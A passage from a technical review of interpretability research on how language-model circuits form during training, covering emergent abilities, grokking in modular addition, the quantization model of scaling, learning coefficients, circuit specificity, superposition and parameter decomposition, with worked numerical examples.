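Tigges and colleagues suggest that frequency explains why Pythia models of different sizes learn skills at similar times. They refer to the quantization model of neural scaling, a hypothesis that models learn separate skills in order of how often each is useful. Suppose a skill takes a million useful examples to learn. If it helps on one token in 1,000, the model learns it after a billion tokens, and if it helps on one in 10,000, after 10 billion. This calculation doesn't depend on model size, so models of every size should learn the skill after the same number of tokens.

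The number of useful examples affects whether a circuit forms, but doesn't by itself determine when it forms. In Aoyama and colleagues' copying experiments, the point at which induction heads began to form depended mainly on batch size and passage length, not on how much the text repeated itself. With too little repetition, the heads did not form at all.

The two LLM360 models learned from very different mixtures, one with a lot of code and the other mostly natural language, yet the orders in which they learned tasks had a correlation of 0.87. The order evidently changes little even when the data changes a lot. But both mixtures probably contain far more opportunities to copy a word than to translate one, so task frequency could still produce much of the shared order.

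Difficulty is the hardest of the three to test because researchers have few ways to measure it independently of how late a model learns something. One attempt uses a language model's ratings of features, but these predict timing only weakly. Composite tasks are harder by construction, but they also depend on more steps.

Dependence on earlier components is the explanation with the best experimental support, at least for copying. In two-layer models, in-context learning appeared earlier when smeared keys made induction heads easier to build. In the clamping experiments, one part of the circuit learned smoothly once the others were in place. For most larger circuits, researchers have observed the order of appearance but have not tested what causes it.

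A component can form before the one whose output it clearly uses. In the finished circuit for Mary and John, the name movers rely on the steering heads, yet Dahiya and Blondin's results suggest that the model learned to copy names before it learned to suppress the wrong one. Copying a name that has already appeared helps predict ordinary text even without the steering heads, so training could produce the name movers first.

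## Gradual and sudden formation

A circuit can seem to form gradually or suddenly, depending on whether researchers measure the weights, the circuit's effect on the model's output, or the model's score on a test. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so no change is strictly instantaneous. A change counts as sudden if most of it happens in a small part of the training run.

The induction circuit shows how these measures can diverge. The correct position's attention score is the product of the strengths of the previous-token head and the induction head. Suppose both strengths grow at the same steady rate and 99 other positions keep a score of 0. Suppose also that the model's answer counts as right on a test once the correct position gets more than half of the attention.

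| Strength of each head | Attention score | Attention to the correct position | Test answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1% | Wrong |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3% | Wrong |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 9% | Wrong |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 36% | Wrong |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 84% | Right |
| 3.0 | 9.00 | 99% | Right |

The strengths grow at a steady rate, but most of the rise in attention happens between strengths of 1.5 and 2.5, and the test answer changes all at once. In real training, the growth of the strengths also speeds up, which makes the rise in attention even sharper.

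### When ten tokens must all be right

Many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is correct. If errors are independent, the probability of getting all ten tokens of an answer right is the probability of getting one right, raised to the tenth power.

| Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
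| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

As a model improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 per token, its score in the last column barely changes, but a similar further improvement raises that score from 3% to 35%. The size of the test also matters, because on 100 questions a model at 0.5 would most likely get none right and appear to have no ability at all.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to challenge reports of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. The debate was about model size, but the arithmetic also applies to checkpoints of a single model.

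"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer had four or five digits and every digit had to be right, the ability appeared suddenly in the largest models. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance at getting every digit right.

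Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities on these tasks, over 92% appeared under just two metrics: whether the output exactly matched the target text, and whether the most probable multiple-choice option was correct. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by scoring them with an arbitrary cutoff. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities came from the choice of metric, but left open whether language models can have others.

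### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

If the choice of metric fully explained sudden jumps, every jump would disappear under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training more than 30 models and comparing their scores on 12 datasets with their pretraining loss. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, all models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

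For the exam questions, the bend remained when the team measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. It also appeared in the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, although this score had already been improving before the bend. The model could have made that early improvement without knowing any answers. With four options, a model that guesses at random with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, and it can lower this to 0.75 by giving every option a probability of 25%.

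Du and colleagues found that performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below the threshold. The climb would look even more gradual if plotted against training time, because the loss falls more slowly late in training. Their result is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, but weaker evidence that they arrive suddenly.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. The scores of models that differed only in their random seed fell into separate clusters. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. Averaging across runs can hide this split. If three runs out of ten learn a skill perfectly and seven don't learn it at all, the average score is 30%, though no run scores 30%. As models get larger and more runs learn the skill,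 the average rises smoothly, even though each run either has the skill or lacks it.

The statistics behind the BIG-Bench result are also open to dispute. Schaeffer's team flagged possible emergence with a score that divides a model family's total improvement by its typical improvement from one size to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the typical step, the median of 5, 10 and 70, is 10 points. The emergence score is therefore 8.5, which was too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point jump at the end.

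*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Because these measures are continuous, thresholds in the metrics can't explain the jumps. But word length and vocabulary both describe which words a model uses, so they aren't independent evidence of a sudden change.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when researchers change the metric, test examples and prompt, and when they check the mechanism. Checking the mechanism takes the most work, because researchers have to know which circuit to look for.

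### How a small network learns to add

The best-known case of a circuit forming unnoticed comes from grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples perfectly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network.

The task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For instance, 100 + 30 = 130, and 130 − 113 = 17. A one-layer transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800 pairs, for 40,000 epochs, each a full pass through the training set. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%.

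The trained network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. The token vectors turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two numbers using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
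3. The output weights give every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest when c is the correct sum.

One frequency is enough in principle to identify the correct answer, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 14, the correct answer to 100 + 30, which is 17, gets a score of 1, and the wrong answer 25 gets 0.998. The network therefore adds up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 gets a score of 5 and 25 gets only 1.40, because the waves all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

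Several measurements support this account. A sum of these five waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) expected from guessing.

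### What happens before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back through training and measure it separately from memorisation. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the output, which shows how well the circuit performs alone. They also calculated the loss on the training pairs with these frequencies removed, which shows how well the network performs without the circuit.

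| Epochs | Phase | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit grew for 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden improvement on test data came only during the clean-up, when the network lost its memorised answers.

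The circuit can be present without improving test accuracy. Suppose that for an unseen pair, the circuit raises the score of the right answer by 3, but the weights that memorised other pairs raise the score of a wrong answer by 5, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the memorised contribution then shrinks steadily from 5 to 2, the network switches to the right answer when that contribution falls below 3. During training, both contributions change gradually, but the switch happens at one moment, and it happens for many pairs at around the same time, so test accuracy rises suddenly.

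Weight decay drives the clean-up by shrinking every weight a little at each step, so a weight persists only if it keeps lowering the loss. Once the generalising circuit gets the training pairs right, the memorised answers no longer help much, and the circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and didn't happen without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes the network as two families of circuits, one that generalises and one that memorises, and hypothesises that no others matter for the loss in modular addition.

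Networks can learn different procedures for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work obtained qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition by changing the training settings.

Researchers can also easily miss a procedure by measuring it in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also grok, but they seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they convert multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis computed frequencies over the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, only a few frequencies remained.

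The two losses that reveal the circuit's growth depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. This limits how useful such measures are for prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't use theirs to tell in advance when the jump will come.

### Does text pretraining work like this?

A language model usually trains on most of its text once or a few times, whereas the addition network trained on the same pairs 40,000 times. A network can memorise all its training examples early on only if the dataset is small and repeated. Du and colleagues point out that pretraining normally underfits, meaning that the model does not fully learn its training text. They add that a model could still fit some patterns completely, such as the addition problems in its text, while underfitting everything else.

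Nanda and colleagues found that the long delay in grokking between the drops in training and test loss depends on repetition. When they gave the network enough training pairs, both losses still dropped sharply, but they dropped together. Delayed generalisation is therefore a poor model of ordinary pretraining, except perhaps for passages that recur often. The finding that a circuit can grow before a test detects it applies better to pretraining. In larger models, for example, prefix matching improves slightly before copying accuracy does, and attention shifts to people's names during the plateau before factual recall.

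The addition network also has only one task and one circuit that solves it. A language model may be forming thousands of procedures at the same time, which raises the question of why its overall loss is so smooth.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models learn the most useful skills first during training. It treats each skill, such as retrieving a fact or running an algorithm, as a separate unit, or quantum, that the model has either learned or not.

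The smooth curve follows from how often the model needs each skill. Rank the skills from the most to the least common, and suppose that a random token needs skill k with probability

p(k) = k^−(1+a) / Z

Here a is a positive number and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that the model learns a skill after using it T times. In D tokens of training data, it uses skill k about D × p(k) times, so the last skill it learns, skill n, satisfies D × p(n) = T. Solving for n gives

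n = (D / (Z × T))^(1/(1+a))

The number of learned skills therefore grows as D^(1/(1+a)). If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount, Δ, on the tokens that need it, the excess loss that remains comes from the skills beyond n:

excess loss = Δ × (p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …) ≈ Δ × n^−a / (a × Z)

Substituting the expression for n shows that the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve researchers observe when they train models on more data.

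When a = 1, the number of skills grows with the square root of the data, and the excess loss falls in the same proportion. With 100 times as much data, the model learns 10 times as many skills and has about a tenth of the excess loss. The individual jumps soon become too small to see. The first skill removes 61% of the excess loss, the 11th about 9% of what is left, and the 101st about 1%.

Michaud and colleagues estimated a for language from how the loss changes with model size. If every skill uses the same number of weights, the excess loss should be proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −a. Six Pythia models gave a value of about 0.083, although a seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend. With this value, doubling the data would increase the number of skills by 90% but lower the excess loss by only 5%, because most of the new skills would be very rare.

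### Testing the model on a task with known parts

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task made up of separate skills. Each input was a string of zeros and ones, with a label for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask had its own three positions in the string, and the network had to output whether the number of ones at those positions was odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed the formula above, with a = 0.4.

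On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, so the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. A smooth loss curve can therefore consist entirely of sudden drops. Averaging would also hide a large, sudden improvement on a few tokens in a language model. If the loss on one token in 1,000 suddenly fell by 3 nats, the overall loss would fall by only 0.003 nats.

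The experiment shows that the explanation can work, but the team designed the data so that it would. The main question is whether natural text also consists of such units.

### Looking for separate skills in text

If a smooth average loss hides sudden jumps, the loss on single tokens should show them. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next, as expected, but on most it improved at several sizes.

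The quantization model is consistent with this if most tokens need several skills. Predicting the next word of a physics lecture might draw on grammar, vocabulary and physics, and each new skill would lower the loss a little more. But many small drops look like a gradual decline, so these curves aren't evidence for the quantization model over one in which everything improves gradually. Even the sharp drops are uncertain evidence, because the team had only one model of each size and some of the drops could be differences between training runs.

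The team also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with near certainty and calculated the gradient of each token's loss with respect to all the model's weights. They then grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, since predictions that rely on the same components should have similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, and the correct token was a different number each time.

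The sizes of these groups provide a numerical test of the theory. With a = 0.083, a group's size should be proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.08. The team measured an exponent of about −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two values compatible. But an uncertainty of 0.2 allows exponents from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to values of a from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the data would lower the excess loss by 3% at the lowest value of a and by 19% at the highest. The test could have contradicted the theory, but because this range is so wide, the result supports the theory only weakly.

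Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a language model learns comes in discrete units. They also suggest that skills may depend on one another, which their model doesn't account for. For example, the heads of an induction circuit are useful mainly together.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in the frequency of subtasks from more basic assumptions about the data, which supports the theory's idea that there are many skills of very unequal frequency. But in its account, networks learn these skills gradually and in parallel rather than one after another, which fits better with the overlapping stages in Pythia's training.

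### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

Some sudden changes are large enough to show in the overall loss. One is the phase change in which induction heads form. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes another in masked language models. Unlike the models discussed so far, these fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

Early in training, the model's loss drops steeply, and the study divides this period into two transitions. In the first, the model develops syntactic attention, where heads attend between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In the second, it learns to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in difficult cases. Both transitions also appear on scales without thresholds, so the choice of metric alone doesn't explain them.

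The order means that the attention pattern could not have resulted from the grammatical ability. It also fits the study's view that networks tend to learn simple functions early, including syntactic attention. As with copying, heads change where they attend before the model's abilities change, and both changes are fairly abrupt.

### Measuring how much a head has learned

The methods described so far require researchers to know which ability or circuit to look for. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers a measure called the local learning coefficient that needs only the weights and the loss. The coefficient describes how precisely the weights have to be set for the model to keep its current loss.

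Some nearby weight settings have a loss within a small margin of the current one. If halving that margin shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of 2^λ, the coefficient is λ. For a single weight w with a loss of w², a margin of ε allows values up to √ε in either direction. Halving the margin shrinks this range by a factor of 2^½, so the coefficient is ½. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, so the range shrinks by a factor of only 2^¼ and the coefficient is ¼. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights make little or no difference to the loss.

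*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applied the local learning coefficient to single heads by holding all other weights fixed. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. It learned word pairs first, then longer combinations of words, and then formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads.

The heads had similar coefficients early in training, then diverged. When the team grouped the coefficient curves by shape alone, the groups matched the head types they had identified by other means. Second-layer heads that follow a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets, ended with low coefficients, while heads that store many common word combinations ended with high ones. The coefficient therefore separates algorithms from lookup tables without any description of what the heads do.

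It can also show what kind of text a head has specialised in. One of the two induction heads had a clearly higher coefficient than the other on computer code, though their coefficients were almost equal on general text. Ablating this head supported the idea that it had specialised in code, since the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

These curves show heads gradually becoming different over thousands of steps. But the method used for these estimates assumes that the weights have settled at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The team trusts the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

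### Maps of what each head supports

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows the same small model using a related measure, susceptibility, which shows whether a head supports or opposes a particular prediction. The researchers consider many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring those that keep the loss low. For each change, they measure the rise in the model's overall loss and the rise in the loss on one token minus the average rise. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between these two quantities across these changes.

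Suppose three such changes raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the extra loss on the token "cat" is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Changes that damage the head also damage this prediction more than most others, which suggests the head supports the prediction. A positive value would suggest the head makes "cat" less likely, perhaps by promoting another token.

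The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 such numbers. Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens on a two-dimensional map, with similar numbers close together. At step 900, when the model had learned word pairs, different kinds of token were still mixed. Between steps 900 and 9,000, tokens that begin words, tokens that end words and other kinds separated quickly. Repeated word pairs moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed, mostly before step 17,500. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate group, which the team linked to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting them.

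Three more runs with different random seeds produced similar maps. The method that flattens 16 dimensions into two distorts distances, so the maps' layout can mislead. The team also averaged the susceptibilities for each kind of token, and these averages changed at the same stages.

The maps make the heads look more different than they are. A single direction, roughly the average over all heads, explained 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. Most of this variation reflects whether a token is generally easy or hard for the heads to support, and a small but growing share reflects the heads' specialised roles.

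### Changes in the weights as a whole

A cruder approach is to measure only the size of the weights, without examining individual heads or tokens. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a study by the AI safety company Conjecture, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The weights start with a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large values are extremely rare. Training gives most weight matrices heavier tails, so a few weights become much larger than the rest. In the MLPs, this happened within the first few thousand steps. In the query, key and value matrices, it happened fairly suddenly at around step 20,000. The attention output matrices kept a nearly normal distribution throughout.

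The overall size of the MLP weights rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined, except in the largest model, where it mostly levelled off. Conjecture attributes the decline to weight decay. The decline resembles the clean-up in the addition network, but these measurements don't show that the models were discarding memorised answers.

The shift at step 20,000 comes after about 42 billion tokens, long after Pythia's induction heads and name movers have formed. Forming those circuits must therefore change too few weights, or change them too little, to alter the distribution for a whole matrix. Conjecture suspects that the learning rate schedule caused some of the changes at this point, so the shift may not reflect anything the model learned. The schedules also differed inconsistently between the Pythia models.

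## How separate circuits are and how long they last

If a language model contains distinct procedures, removing one circuit should harm its own task and little else. The same circuit should also serve different examples of that task, and its weights should be distinguishable from the rest of the network. Most tests of circuits check none of these predictions. The 26 heads that handle the sentence about Mary and John reproduce most of GPT-2 small's behaviour on that task, but this doesn't show whether the model also needs them to add numbers or close brackets.

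### Reuse, necessity and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a circuit serves many examples of its task and whether it serves only that task. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying the recipient's name, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering two sets of school science questions.

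For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered to the answer and kept the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. The parts were attention heads and whole MLPs in one version, and single MLP neurons in another.

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. The task's circuit is {A, B, C}, because only A, B and C appear in at least half of the examples. The shares are then 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4, so reuse is 67%.

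Necessity compares the damage from removing the task's circuit with the damage from removing an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same types:

necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 90%, and removing random parts leaves 80% while removing the circuit leaves 20%, necessity is 60/90, or 0.67.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other five circuits is removed. If removing a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the others lowers it by an average of 55, the gap is only 5 points.

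| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Averaged gradients are the method Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia. Relevance patching changes the rules by which gradients pass backwards through the network.

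Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit lowers performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Removing a circuit made of neurons mostly harms its own task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern whether they replaced the removed activity with zero or with its average.

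### Why the larger circuits look alike

Some of the low specificity comes from counting a whole MLP as one part. The Gemma models have 26 MLPs and 208 attention heads, and each example's circuit can include up to 24 parts. With averaged gradients, well over 90% of the parts in the Gemma task circuits were MLPs. Any two sets of 24 MLPs chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so these circuits could hardly have been separate. Removing nearly every MLP would also ruin almost any task, whatever its mechanism.

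The overlap was smaller in the Llama models, but still large. In the 3-billion-parameter base model, 14 MLPs and three attention heads belonged to all six task circuits. One of the heads was an attention sink. Another gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logic problems and 47% to the names in the recipient task. This head finds the informative words in different kinds of prompts, so it isn't specific to one task.

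Li and Subramani also removed only the parts of one task's circuit that another's lacked. When they did this for addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the removal hurt accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The low reuse of neurons is also weaker evidence against a common procedure than it appears. In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head can copy "Mary" in one sentence and "Alice" in another, so the procedure stays the same while the content changes. Methods that score neurons or features are also sensitive to content, so measured reuse can be low even when the procedure is shared.

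Whether a circuit is consistent across examples can depend on whether researchers compare the path information takes through the model or the information itself. Li and Subramani studied features from sparse dictionaries in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the recipient-task examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

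### Reuse over four trillion tokens

Li and Subramani tracked reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, using eight checkpoints from its main run of about 4 trillion tokens and two from its two annealing runs, which each added about 51 billion tokens. Annealing is a final stretch of training in which the learning rate falls and the data is more carefully selected. Their circuits consisted of heads and MLPs, and a part now had to appear in 95% of a task's examples to count as shared, so the figures can't be compared directly with those above.

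Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main run, reuse was 19 to 26% on the recipient task, 7 to 19% on addition and at most 15% on the multiple-choice questions. On the logic problems it never exceeded 7%, and by the end no part met the 95% requirement.

Reuse was high early on, but the early circuits can't have been good procedures for most of these tasks, because the model answered them at about chance level for nearly the whole main run. Early in training, a model may have few specialised parts and use the same ones for almost every prompt. Reuse would then fall as the model began to use different parts for different examples.

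Annealing changed the results again, although each annealing run was only a little over 1% as long as the main run. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98%, and reuse rose to 30–33%. On the recipient task, reuse fell to 7%. For larger circuits on this task, containing the top 30% of parts, necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run, but only 9–13% after annealing.

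Necessity may have fallen because the model came to spread the recipient task across more of its parts. But necessity also falls if random removals become more harmful, and OLMo-2-1B has only 272 heads and MLPs, so removing a random tenth of them already does considerable damage. On the colour questions after annealing, removing random parts hurt performance as much as removing the 10% circuit.

### Superposition and the choice of boundary

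In superposition, a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. This works because most features are inactive most of the time.

Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. Feature 1 sets the neurons to (1, 0), feature 2 to (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 to (−0.5, −0.87). Later weights read a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the results.

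| Active features | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the next step sets negative values to zero, a feature that is active alone comes through perfectly. When two features are active at once, they interfere, and each comes through at half strength. This does little harm if the two rarely occur together.

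Suppose a researcher removes the first neuron. Feature 1 disappears, and features 2 and 3 drop to three-quarters of their strength. Three tasks that each use one of these features therefore share a neuron, even though each task has its own feature direction. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing in the network determines whether to draw a circuit's boundary by neurons or by directions.

The circuit found depends on the scoring method as well as the unit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. For circuits of heads and MLPs, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Averaged gradients and relevance patching found circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 on the same task, while the circuits that averaged gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of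 0.56.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for boundaries in the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, wrote each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part of the matrix measures how strongly the input points along one direction, v, and outputs that amount along another direction, u. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

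Different sets of parts can add up to the same matrix. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, can be split into one part that passes on the first coordinate and another that passes on the second. It can also be split into parts that pass on the components along the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input needs just one part of the first split but both parts of the second. Parameter decomposition favors the first split because it uses fewer parts per input.

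To find such a split, the team trained a small function to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. During training, they multiplied each part by a random number between g and 1 and required the altered network to match the original output. A part with an importance of 0 could therefore be wholly or partly removed, while one with an importance of 1 stayed intact. A penalty kept the importances as low as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but the team had not yet tried it on a language model.

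*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. The paper replaced random removals with an adversarial search for the combination of removals that does the most harm. Suppose, for example, that 100 parts are all assigned an importance of 0, but half of them add 1 to some token's score and half subtract 1. Random removals mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 3. Removing only the parts that add 1 shifts it by 50, which shows that the parts were wrongly rated as unimportant.

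This is a stricter version of the completeness test that the GPT-2 small circuit partly failed. The researchers wrote in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that adversarial removal seemed important for identifying which parts of a circuit mattered. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found with other methods.

Many of the parts the researchers found in attention layers spanned several heads. For instance, attention to the previous token was spread across heads, although most studies of copying attribute it to one head. The researchers also edited by hand the weights behind some of the model's predictions about emotions, and the model changed as they expected. This is good evidence that the parts do what the researchers think they do.

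It is weaker evidence that the network was already divided into those parts, because the decomposition method is trained to favour any split in which few parts are active and will produce one as far as it can. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and acknowledge that this presupposes such mechanisms exist in real networks. A LessWrong commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also pointed out that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them are used on every token. Nothing in the data would then favour one split over another.

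*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses less compute. It approximates each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, W ≈ AB, so each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The default method chooses the nonzero entries to preserve the matrix's output on a small sample of the model's activations. Another version uses only the weights.

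When replacing a single matrix, the method matched the accuracy of competing methods with less than 1% of the data they used. On tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, its circuits also needed fewer active connections to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. But the method limits the number of connections by design, so a low count is not evidence that it found the model's own divisions. Sufficiency and necessity don't establish specificity either, as the circuits of heads and MLPs showed.

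### Do sparse models tell us about ordinary ones?

In a model trained with mostly zero weights, the boundaries between circuits are visible because parts with no connection between them can't directly influence each other. This is why Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit could be so small. The finding doesn't establish whether ordinary models close strings the same way, with superposition hiding the boundaries.

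The best evidence that sparse and ordinary models share procedures comes from a task involving brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted from the sparse model's averaging circuit that models would make errors on long lists, and ordinary transformers made those errors. The researchers also trained linear maps, called bridges, to carry changes from a sparse model's activations to an ordinary model's, but they describe those results as preliminary.

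An ordinary model doesn't necessarily use the sparse model's procedure. Ji and colleagues' bracket circuit in Pythia, for example, does more than compute an average. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks differ. Sparse models are probably most useful as a source of specific predictions. If a sparse circuit is predicted to fail on certain inputs, researchers can try those inputs on an ordinary model without first finding its circuit.

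### Arithmetic as a bag of rules of thumb

A behaviour may also have no single algorithm behind it. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found a sparse set of important MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it.

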